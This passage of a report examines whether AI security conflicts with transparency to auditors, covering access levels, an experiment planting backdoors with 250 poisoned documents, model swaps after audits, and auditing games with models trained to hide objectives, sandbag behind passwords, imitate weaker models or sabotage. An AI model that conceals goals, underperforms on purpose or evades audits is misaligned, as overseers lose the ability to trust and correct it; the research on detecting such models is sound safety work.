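# Security as a precondition for trust in AI systems, and whether it conflicts with transparency

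## What security, transparency and an audit mean for an AI system

An AI system is secure to the extent that outsiders cannot steal it, tamper with it or disable it. It is transparent to the extent that people other than its makers can learn how it works and how it behaves. Customers, insurers and governments deciding whether to rely on a system generally want both. An auditor is an outside person or body that checks the system. The developer, the company that trains the system, holds the material an auditor would need to see, and much of it is also what a thief would take.

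This report is mostly about large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and in particular those that developers keep on their own servers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the learned numbers it uses to produce its output, for anyone to download. Auditors can inspect such a model without permission, and the developer is no longer trying to keep it secret.

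### From input to output

A language model writes by predicting what comes next. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses multiplications with fixed numbers, called weights, to combine a token's list with information from the tokens before it, then adds the result back to the list. The weights stay the same for every user and question, and anyone who has a copy of them can run and alter the model. The lists that change from layer to layer are called activations, and every input produces a new set.

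*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers that keeps 4,096 numbers for each token at the end of each layer. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore produces about 131 million activations, counting only those numbers.

After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If there were only three possible tokens, with logits of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Software then draws one token from this distribution, which is the last step in the process as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes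 it. That token is added to the text, and the whole calculation starts again. According to *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024), long answers come from repeating this one-token prediction, although chat products need much more than that.

The weights come from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes in the network, which the training algorithm adjusts when the model makes mistakes. To decide which way to adjust the weights, the algorithm calculates how much the error would change if each one moved slightly. This set of sensitivities is the gradient. The same calculation, applied to inputs, can show which small change to a prompt would most increase the likelihood of a given answer. Answering a question does not require a gradient, so a developer who wants to give one to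 an auditor has to run an extra calculation. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, also relies on gradients.

Customers rarely use a model by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers commonly add a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's text) and classifiers (separate filters that block harmful requests or answers). Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. All of this complicates an audit. For example, an auditor who cannot switch off the filters may be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter.

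### Accuracy, robustness and security

A system is accurate if it gives right answers on ordinary inputs. It is robust if it still gives right answers when the input is unusual or designed to mislead it. A car's vision model can be accurate without being robust. It may read clean stop signs almost without fail, yet mistake one for a speed-limit sign once an attacker has altered the image. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites this failure. In its framework for managing AI risk, NIST treats accuracy and robustness as both helping a system do what its intended use requires. A developer may still have to choose between them. In slides on the subject, Vassilev gave accuracy and robustness to attack as an example of attributes that nobody can maximise together.

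Security concerns what other people can do to the system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the most capable models, define it as the protection of the system, and of the infrastructure, intellectual property and user data around it, against unauthorised access, theft, manipulation and disruption. Security specialists usually divide it into three properties:

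- Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. It fails when a thief copies a model's weights.
- Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the system. It fails when an attacker slips doctored examples into the training data and so plants a backdoor, which is a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger phrase appears.
- Availability means that the system works when people need it. It fails when an attacker floods it with inputs that eat up its computing power, and other users get no answer.

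The boundary between security and robustness is blurred. Vassilev describes an integrity violation as causing incorrect model output, so by that description the altered stop sign is both a security breach and a robustness failure. Plain inaccuracy is not a security breach, and the catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues leaves out flaws that cause errors without an attacker.

A system can only be called secure against particular attackers. A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they already know. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks similarly, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and also by the type of system and the stage of its life when the attack occurs. A student with a public account and a free afternoon belongs in a different threat model from a foreign intelligence service with a recruit on the developer's staff. Limiting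 how many questions an account may ask could stop the student but would do little about the recruit. Auditors belong in a developer's threat model too, since even an honest auditor has a laptop and a password that someone else could steal.

### Three audiences for disclosure

Writers on AI policy use "transparency" for a developer's disclosures to the public, to a regulator, or to an auditor under contract, and which of these is meant matters for security.

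Brundage and colleagues use "transparency" only for full public disclosure. They note that other texts, including the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also use it for information that a company shares privately with a regulator or with firms that build on its model. A typical public disclosure is the system card, a document in which a developer describes a new model's properties and risks. Competitors and attackers also read system cards, and the developer cannot take back a published detail. For this reason, some developers already leave out details of how a model might assist with chemical or biological weapons.

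A regulator can receive material that the public never sees. It checks whether the developer has complied with the law, and may be able to impose a fine if not. The security risk is also different, because protecting the material now depends on the regulator's own defences.

An auditor under contract may get the most access. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. This includes verification, which confirms specific claims, such as how much computing power a training run used, and evaluation, which measures things such as how much a model would help a would-be hacker. The auditor keeps what it sees confidential but can share its conclusions more widely. The board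 might get the full report, and the public a summary or a redacted version. Financial auditors have long worked this way with company accounts.

Information that is too dangerous to publish may be safe enough to show to a few people under controlled conditions, depending on who they are and how secure the setting is. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that the Royal United Services Institute in London produced with Google's support, limits its analysis of such risks to independent evaluators and excludes government regulators. Its findings do not automatically apply to regulators.

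### Degrees of access

The vocabulary for what an auditor may see comes from software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the version that most later work on AI auditing builds on:

- With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else.
- With grey-box access, the auditor also gets some of the internals, such as activations or the probabilities of candidate tokens.
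- With white-box access, the auditor has everything in the model itself, including weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune it.
- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, source code, documentation, details of deployment and the results of the developer's own tests.

Outside-the-box access is separate from access to the model itself. An auditor could have the full training records but only be able to chat with the model, or have full access to the model but no training records. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, which is just short of white-box access because the auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights.

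Papers define the levels of access differently, and readers of audit reports have to watch for this. Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it as "outside-the-box" access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating incidents, a "grey-box" investigator has the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system but cannot see the model's internals. The typical case is a company that runs somebody else's model.

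In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to make such statements more exact. They separated access to the model, information about it and time to do the work, then combined the three into access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
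|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: inputs and outputs, chain of thought, versions saved during training, a version without training to refuse harmful requests, filters on or off | Topics left out of the training data and hazardous topics left in; system prompt and tools; assertions about internal tests; safeguards and their measured performance | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, control over how the software draws tokens, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Adds configuration of tools and data connections, and a detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
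| AL3 | White-box: adds full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards any goal the auditor defines, direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, and rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities that the softmax produces. The figure of 20 business days comes from the EU Code of Practice, under which developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, a term the Code does not define. Charnock and colleagues believe that their access levels match three of the Code's standards, namely best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" methods, but they present this as an interpretation and expect to revise it. When they wrote, the access evaluators got in practice fell some way short of the table. Outside evaluators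 of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and as far as Charnock and colleagues could tell from public information, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

Even these levels are defined differently in different papers. Hurel and colleagues use the same three labels but move the raw chain of thought and the system prompt up to AL2. They also allow an AL2 auditor to see selected activations, which Charnock and colleagues do not list under AL2. A claim that an auditor "had AL2 access" is therefore of little use without a list of what the auditor could access.

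### One suspicion at three levels

Suppose an auditor suspects that a coding model writes sound programs unless the request contains a certain phrase, in which case it inserts a security vulnerability.

At AL1 the auditor can send requests and test the resulting code, read the chain of thought for anything odd, repeat the tests with the filters off, and compare versions saved at different points in training. All of this depends on sending the trigger phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a trigger only three tokens long has a thousand trillion possible forms, and trying them all at a thousand requests a second would take more than 30,000 years. The auditor therefore has to guess, and if nothing turns up, cannot tell whether the model is clean or the guesses were wrong.

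With AL2, an auditor can find signs of a behaviour without seeing the behaviour itself. The flawed line of code might have a probability of one in a million after an ordinary request and one in a thousand after a request that resembles the trigger. A few dozen samples probably wouldn't show the flaw in either case, but log-probabilities would show the thousandfold difference, provided that the interface scores lines the auditor supplies. The auditor could also fine-tune the model on data it chooses and see whether a dormant behaviour appears.

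At AL3 the auditor no longer has to guess at random, because gradients indicate which changes to the request would most raise the score of the flawed line, and a search can follow them. If the auditor has some examples of flawed output, it can record the activations behind flawed and sound code and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* explains that in models of this design only the last position in the prompt draws on the whole input, which makes it a natural place to look. The auditor can then overwrite those activations and check whether the flaw disappears. A detailed breakdown of the training data could also point to the source of the behaviour, and transcripts of internal tests might reveal that the developer's own staff had come across it months earlier.

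None of these methods is certain to work, though Casper and colleagues argue from a large body of research that the deeper ones find problems that black-box tests miss. The items that make an audit strong are largely those a developer has most reason to protect. An auditor can use gradients to find a hidden trigger, but an attacker can use them to find a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, and the training records would be useful to a competitor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the general point that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. This raises the questions of whether a developer can let an auditor use these items without leaking them, and how much an audit is worth if the developer cannot.

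## The argument that accuracy and security must come first

An audit gives evidence about the model that the auditor examined. Customers rely on the model that answers them, and that may be a different one if somebody has broken into the developer's systems since. Some writers conclude from this that a developer has to make an AI system accurate and secure before anything else it does to earn trust can count for much. Their argument has three premises:

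1. People have good reason to trust a system only if it does what its developer claims, including when somebody is trying to make it fail.
2. If a system is insecure, an attacker can alter it, or make it fail at a moment of the attacker's choosing.
3. Evidence about accuracy, fairness or safety describes the system as it was during testing. It does not carry over to a system that an attacker may have altered.

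Therefore, no such evidence justifies trust unless the system is also secure. Premise 1 covers accuracy, since a system that gives wrong answers when nobody is attacking it does not do what its developer claims. Premise 3 needs the most care, because "may have altered" can mean anything from a remote possibility to a near certainty.

### Who makes the argument

*Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. Tallam works at the security company Sentinel.AI and the University of California, Berkeley. The paper is a survey and contains no new experiment. Tallam calls security a "foundational prerequisite" and points out that an attacker can use specially crafted inputs to manipulate even a system that its makers have carefully aligned with human values. Logs and audit trails also need protection, since they are only useful as evidence if intruders could not edit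 them. Tallam also warns that transparency can expose details of a model that help attackers.

A looser version of the argument appears in policy debates. *Why policymakers worldwide must prioritise security for AI*, an undated opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy website, draws heavily on material from AIShield, a security vendor, and the OECD disclaims the views in it. One of its warning examples is Tessa, an eating-disorder charity's chatbot that gave dangerous advice to people seeking help. The piece mentions no attacker in that case, so Tessa is better evidence for putting accuracy first than for putting security first.

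NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk puts something close to accuracy first, but it doesn't give security the same position. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) includes a diagram of seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. "Valid and reliable" is the base because NIST considers it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. A system is valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of its intended use, and reliable if it keeps performing as required, without failure, for a given period. Security is one of several characteristics that rest on this base, along with safety, privacy and fairness. "Accountable and transparent" is drawn vertically beside the others because it relates to all of them. NIST also writes that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics.

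NIST is revising the framework. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those instructions could affect how the framework covers fairness, but they do not concern the arrangement of the diagram. The programme's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, also lists an April 2026 concept note for a companion document on critical infrastructure.

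The EU AI Act sets accuracy and security requirements in a single article for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or decide university admissions. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and by what measure. Where appropriate, the security measures must address poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

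Advocates of security first can cite Article 15 of the EU AI Act as proof that lawmakers take security seriously, but the Act does not rank it above other duties. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) describe the article as one of seven provisions that set requirements for high-risk systems, and they read the Act as requiring companies to balance all seven. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues take this difference to mean a slightly lower standard for security, perhaps because a company has more control over its own errors than over other people's attacks. The article also requires organisational measures for robustness but mentions only technical ones for cybersecurity. This omission is odd, because preventing attackers from bribing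 employees is partly an organisational problem.

### An attack that ordinary tests can miss

Premise 2 matters only if attackers can alter a model without anyone noticing. Some of the best evidence comes from a joint experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many doctored documents an attacker would have to slip into a model's training text to plant a backdoor. In earlier studies, researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. That would be an enormous amount of text for a large model, so larger models seemed harder to poison.

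The team trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. It trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, which researchers consider an efficient use of computing power, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, the team also tried half and double that amount. It mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random and ran each of the 24 combinations three times.

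The backdoor was low-stakes. It was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers tested it by giving the models 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of their outputs. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is, and a rise of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably deteriorated. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

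Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether this worked, even when the researchers increased the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests. It also scored about as well on standard language benchmarks as a model fine-tuned on clean data, so an auditor who ran only those benchmarks would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

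It is unclear how far this applies to commercial models. The team did not test whether a backdoor from early training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. Anthropic says the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. It also thinks attackers find it harder to get any particular document into a training set than to produce enough documents.

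Securing a model's finished weights does not protect against data poisoning, because the flaw is already in them. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, since the attacker has to choose the documents first and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. To confirm that a model has not been poisoned, outsiders will probably need access to its training data.

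### What a swapped model does to an audit

An attacker can also wait until the audit is over and then replace the approved model with another, which would destroy much of the audit's value.

Suppose that a customer thinks a model is safe with probability 0.70. A safe model passes the audit 95% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 models like this, 700 would be safe, of which 665 would pass, and 300 would be unsafe, of which 60 would pass. A pass therefore raises the customer's confidence to about 0.92:

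P(safe, given a pass) = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.665 / 0.725 ≈ 0.92

The customer may also face a 30% chance that somebody has swapped the deployed model for an unsafe one, regardless of the audit result. The model in use is then safe only if the original was safe and has not been swapped. Without an audit, the customer's confidence that the model in use is safe is 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. If the original passes an audit, it is 0.70 × 0.917 = 0.64. A pass therefore adds 0.15 to the customer's confidence, compared with 0.22 when there is no risk of a swap.

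Even if the audit never made a mistake, a pass would leave confidence at only 0.70, because in three cases out of ten customers would be using a different model. But the example also shows that premise 3 is too strong. Unless a swap is certain, the audit still provides some evidence about the model customers use, though that evidence weakens as a swap becomes more likely.

The auditor could instead test the model that customers are using, after any swap. If swapped-in models fail as often as other unsafe ones, a pass would raise confidence from 0.49 to 0.82. But a competent attacker would install a model with a backdoor that behaves well under testing. If that model passed 95% of the time, as a safe one does, a pass would raise confidence only to 0.59. One proposed remedy is attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of exactly which model it is running.

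Test results can also stop applying when no one has attacked the system. Nolte and colleagues mention hospitals that upgrade their X-ray machines, which may change the image format and cause a model to make new mistakes. A customer who wants test results to stay valid therefore has to watch for ordinary changes as well as intruders.

### What "first" could mean

"Security first" could mean that trust is logically impossible without security, that security work has to happen earlier, or that security should get money and staff first. Tallam makes all three claims, but they are not equally convincing.

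The claim that trust requires accuracy and security is mostly right. Nobody has good reason to rely on a system that gives wrong answers or that any stranger can rewrite. How much security a system needs depends on the threat model, though, and a system on an isolated computer in a locked room may need little beyond the lock. Several things can also be necessary at once. NIST writes that trustworthy AI depends on accountability and that accountability presupposes transparency. If that is correct, transparency is necessary too, and there is no logical reason to rank security above it.

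Tallam proposes three phases, in which an organisation first hardens its data, models and pipelines, then adds safety measures such as transparent decision-making and accountability, and then keeps improving both. Some of this order is hard to avoid. A developer has to screen its training text before training on it, and if it starts keeping secure logs in June, it will have no reliable record of what happened in May. But Tallam also describes security as a continuous process, and Nolte and colleagues explain that nobody can anticipate every attack and that attackers adapt to new defences. The AI Act accordingly allows for some remaining risk. If accountability had to wait until the security phase was complete, it would never begin, so somebody has to decide when security is good enough, and Tallam sets no threshold.

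Tallam also recommends the ranking as a guide to "resource allocation and risk triage". Whether it is a good guide depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose that the developer in the example can afford either an audit or protection that rules out a swap, and that the two cost the same:

| Chance of a swap | Neither | Protection only | Passed audit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
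| 30% | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

Protection raises the customer's confidence more than the audit does when the chance of a swap is 30%, but less when it is 10%. The two are equal at about 24%. This comparison assumes that the model passes the audit, so it leaves out the value of warning customers away from a model that fails. It still suggests that a developer with badly protected servers should secure them before paying for an elaborate audit, while one with good defences may do better to spend its next dollar on the audit.

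Regulators may have less reason than developers to prioritize accuracy, because companies have commercial reasons to pursue it anyway. In the impact assessment for the AI Act, which Nolte and colleagues quote, the European Commission accepted that a company would have to make sure its product worked even if no rule required it. The Commission wanted the rule to make substandard companies improve.

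### Objections

A developer's claim that its system is secure also needs checking, because outsiders otherwise have to take it on trust. NIST observes that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair. The argument is circular if openness has to wait for security but nobody can confirm security without some openness. Accuracy claims have the same problem. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as leaving the choice of accuracy measure to the company. Researchers often measure robustness by how far accuracy falls under difficult conditions, so a model may look more robust on one accuracy measure than on another, and a company could pick the flattering one.

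Someone who puts security first can reply that an auditor needs different access to check a developer's defences than to check its model. The auditor can test whether the weights are well guarded by reviewing staff permissions and security logs and trying to break in, without examining how the model works. Once the defences have passed, the developer can let outsiders examine the model itself. This breaks the circle, but it means giving up the claim that security work comes before outside scrutiny, since the auditor is there from the start. Tallam seems to accept this, and calls for ongoing security audits. The paper also suggests research on zero-knowledge proofs, which could let outsiders confirm a model's integrity without seeing its weights.

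None of this requires the developer to tell the public how its defences work. However, Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule of cryptography, is that a system should remain secure even if its design becomes known.

Putting security first can postpone accountability. A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can always say that its system is not yet secure enough for outside inspection. Meanwhile, customers keep using the system, and anyone it has harmed has to wait for an explanation. Tallam would answer that accountability itself depends on security, because an investigator cannot rely on records that an intruder may have changed. That is a good reason to protect the records early, but it doesn't justify keeping auditors out while the developer secures the rest of the system.

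The argument for delay also applies more to publication than to an audit under contract. A developer may have good reason not to publish the details of its safety filters yet, but no good reason to withhold them from an auditor. A developer that does need time could commit in advance to letting auditors in on a set date or once it reaches a set level of security.

**A secure and accurate system can still be unjust.** NIST lists "highly secure but unfair systems" among undesirable ones. Part of the problem is that an average can hide differences between groups. Suppose a system is right 97% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 77% of the time for the rest. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but members of the smaller group get a wrong answer almost one time in four. Nolte and colleagues read the AI Act as requiring separate accuracy figures for the specific groups on whom a company intends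 to use a system, and those figures would expose the gap.

Better measurement does not reveal every injustice. NIST gives the example of a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups but which people with disabilities cannot use. A government could also build a system to identify members of a persecuted minority. Greater accuracy would make that system more harmful, and good security would make it harder to stop.

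NIST's plans for incident response make a similar distinction. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* (2026) notes that "a technically secure system can still cause harm" and reports that the agency is considering one set of guidance for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

Defenders of the argument usually reply that they claim only that security is necessary for trust, not that it is sufficient. A fair system would not stay fair for long if attackers could alter it at will. This is a sound defence of the logical claim, but it does little to help a developer with a well-guarded system and a credible complaint of discrimination decide whether to work on security or fairness next. NIST holds that such choices depend on the context and the values at stake, and that organisations should make them transparently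 and be able to justify them.

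## What auditors can find at each level of access

When a developer keeps auditors out for security reasons, it and its customers miss whatever the auditors would have found. In 2024, Casper and colleagues made the first full case that this loss is large, drawing on earlier research without running experiments of their own. Since then, several teams have tested the claim by planting flaws in models and giving auditors different tools to find them. Their results support some parts of the argument much better than others.

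### The case for looking inside

Auditors with black-box access can show that a flaw exists, but they cannot try enough inputs to rule one out, as with the hidden trigger phrase. The questions they choose also bias the results, and a developer that knows those questions can train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers helps little, because the reasons language models give often don't match how they reached the answer.

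Gradients make the search for inputs that make a model misbehave much faster. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as slow substitutes for gradient searches, in which the attacker estimates gradients from many answers, or builds an attack on an open model and tries it on a closed one. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open models. Gradient searches also find prompts that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be unlikely to type. White-box auditors can also alter the activations directly while the model is running. If the model stays safe, they have better evidence that no ordinary prompt will make it misbehave, although the studies cited for this link are of vision models.

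Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare the answers given to conservatives and liberals, but finding no pandering covers only the questions asked. With white-box access, the auditor can train a probe to predict a user's politics from the model's internals. If the probe fails, the model may not hold the information it would need to pander. If it succeeds, the auditor has learned less, because a model can represent a user's politics without acting on them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

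An auditor who can fine-tune a model can measure how much dangerous knowledge a thief with the weights would recover. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge often survives, and further training on a small number of examples can make it accessible again.

Records of the development process help auditors decide where to look. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful content and child sexual abuse material that earlier checks had missed. If the records show that an unrepresentative group supplied the training examples, an auditor knows which biases to test for. The developer's code also saves time, since getting fine-tuning to work properly on an unfamiliar model can take weeks.

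Black-box tests are useful too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats them as the minimum for any informative audit, partly because they show how the system will behave in practice and work on any kind of model. Google went further in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act, and claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as input/output auditing, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

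### Games with a planted flaw

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a secret flaw and another team tries to find it. Anthropic researchers led by Samuel Marks published one in March 2025. They gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting faults in how training scores a model's answers instead of doing what its makers want. They planted the objective using documents that described the behaviour, then trained the model to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model through an interface did not.

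This result fits the argument of Casper and colleagues best, but it comes from one model and one black-box team, which may have been less skilled or less lucky. It also doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder auditing game. A model is sandbagging when it hides what it can do. This matters because developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide what safeguards a model needs. The UK AI Security Institute ran the game with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. One team prepared five models. Two of them, named Cedar and Oak, did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The other three were honest, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, to arouse suspicion.

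In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try prompts and train probes on the activations, but they could not use gradients or fine-tune. They classified one model in five correctly. They suspected all three honest models and said they were confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Cedar's makers had trained it to imitate a much smaller model, so its wrong answers looked like the honest mistakes of a weak system. The probes consistently gave Cedar high deception scores, but they also reacted to double negatives in other models, so the auditors didn't trust them.

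The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. They took one correct answer to a test question from a stronger model and trained models on it. Cedar's scores jumped, and the auditors raised their estimate that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also cleared one of the honest models. But they wrongly became less suspicious of Oak, and they classified two of the five models correctly, fewer than random guessing would average. They had run out of time to try the method on the hacking exercises where Oak was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 percentage points.

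Fine-tuning was therefore the most useful access in the game, even though it did not produce a win. It is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it, because honest models sometimes improve too. One gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this fine-tuning before they measure capabilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. They also warn that a model with a password may be easier to unlock than one that has its own reasons for hiding an ability, and that ten models, including those from a trial game, are too few to estimate detection rates reliably.

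Auditors do better when a model doesn't try to hide what it is doing. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which a human and an automated auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behavior.

### How much the internals add

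Human auditors can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh as often as needed, so researchers have begun to use them as auditors.

Sheshadri and colleagues used this approach to compare tools. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and taught them not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right.

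With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write the beginnings of many texts, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. Two other tools also used a second model to write many varied prompts. One made the audited model write the user's side of a conversation and reached 53.2%, and the other made it begin its answer with words the second model supplied and reached 51.6%. When the agent had to use the same three techniques without a second model, it did no better than with ordinary chat. All of these tools count as black-box, although an ordinary chat window does not offer them.

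White-box tools did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained more robustly against confession. With one tool, which nudged the models' activations towards honesty, the overall success rate fell to 22.3%. The nudged models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on those.

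Access to a model's internals helped in some cases. One group of models argued against AI regulation when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features a person can label. But with two of the black-box tools, the agent found it in 15.

A tool can also look useful merely because the auditor asked poor questions beforehand. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tried to rule this out. They trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, for example "yes if oversight is low, logging is off and risk is above 70". A third of the copies explained their rule truthfully, a third had no training in explanation, and a third confidently gave a false rule. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to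 predict others. Its average accuracy was as follows:

| What the auditor saw | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and whatever explanation the model gave | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and the best gradient-based tool | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Zhong and colleagues found that when a model explained itself honestly, asking it worked better than looking inside. When it didn't, gradients added about four or five points. Sparse autoencoders and the other tools they tried gave no reliable improvement. Their analysis suggests that gradients identify the facts a decision depends on, while the other tools mostly show which facts appear in the question.

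Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such tool can add. For an auditor who makes perfect use of the evidence,

0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I*/2)

where *I* is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's answer, beyond what the auditor already has from the question, the earlier decisions and any explanation. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If a tool supplies 0.02 nats, accuracy cannot rise by more than 10 percentage points. The zero on the left means that a perfect auditor never does worse for seeing more. The trouble that the honesty tool caused for Sheshadri and colleagues' agent is a reminder that real auditors can.

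The value of white-box tools also depends on the flaw. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), a study of biases planted in clinical models, all three white-box methods helped an auditing agent uncover racial bias, but steering the activations made the agent worse at uncovering age bias. Nearly all this evidence comes from flaws that researchers planted through narrow fine-tuning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a tool that finds these flaws will also find ones that arise naturally.

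### Trading access for data or computing power

An auditor who cannot see inside a model might be able to ask it more questions or analyse the answers with more computing power. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how far this makes up for the missing access.

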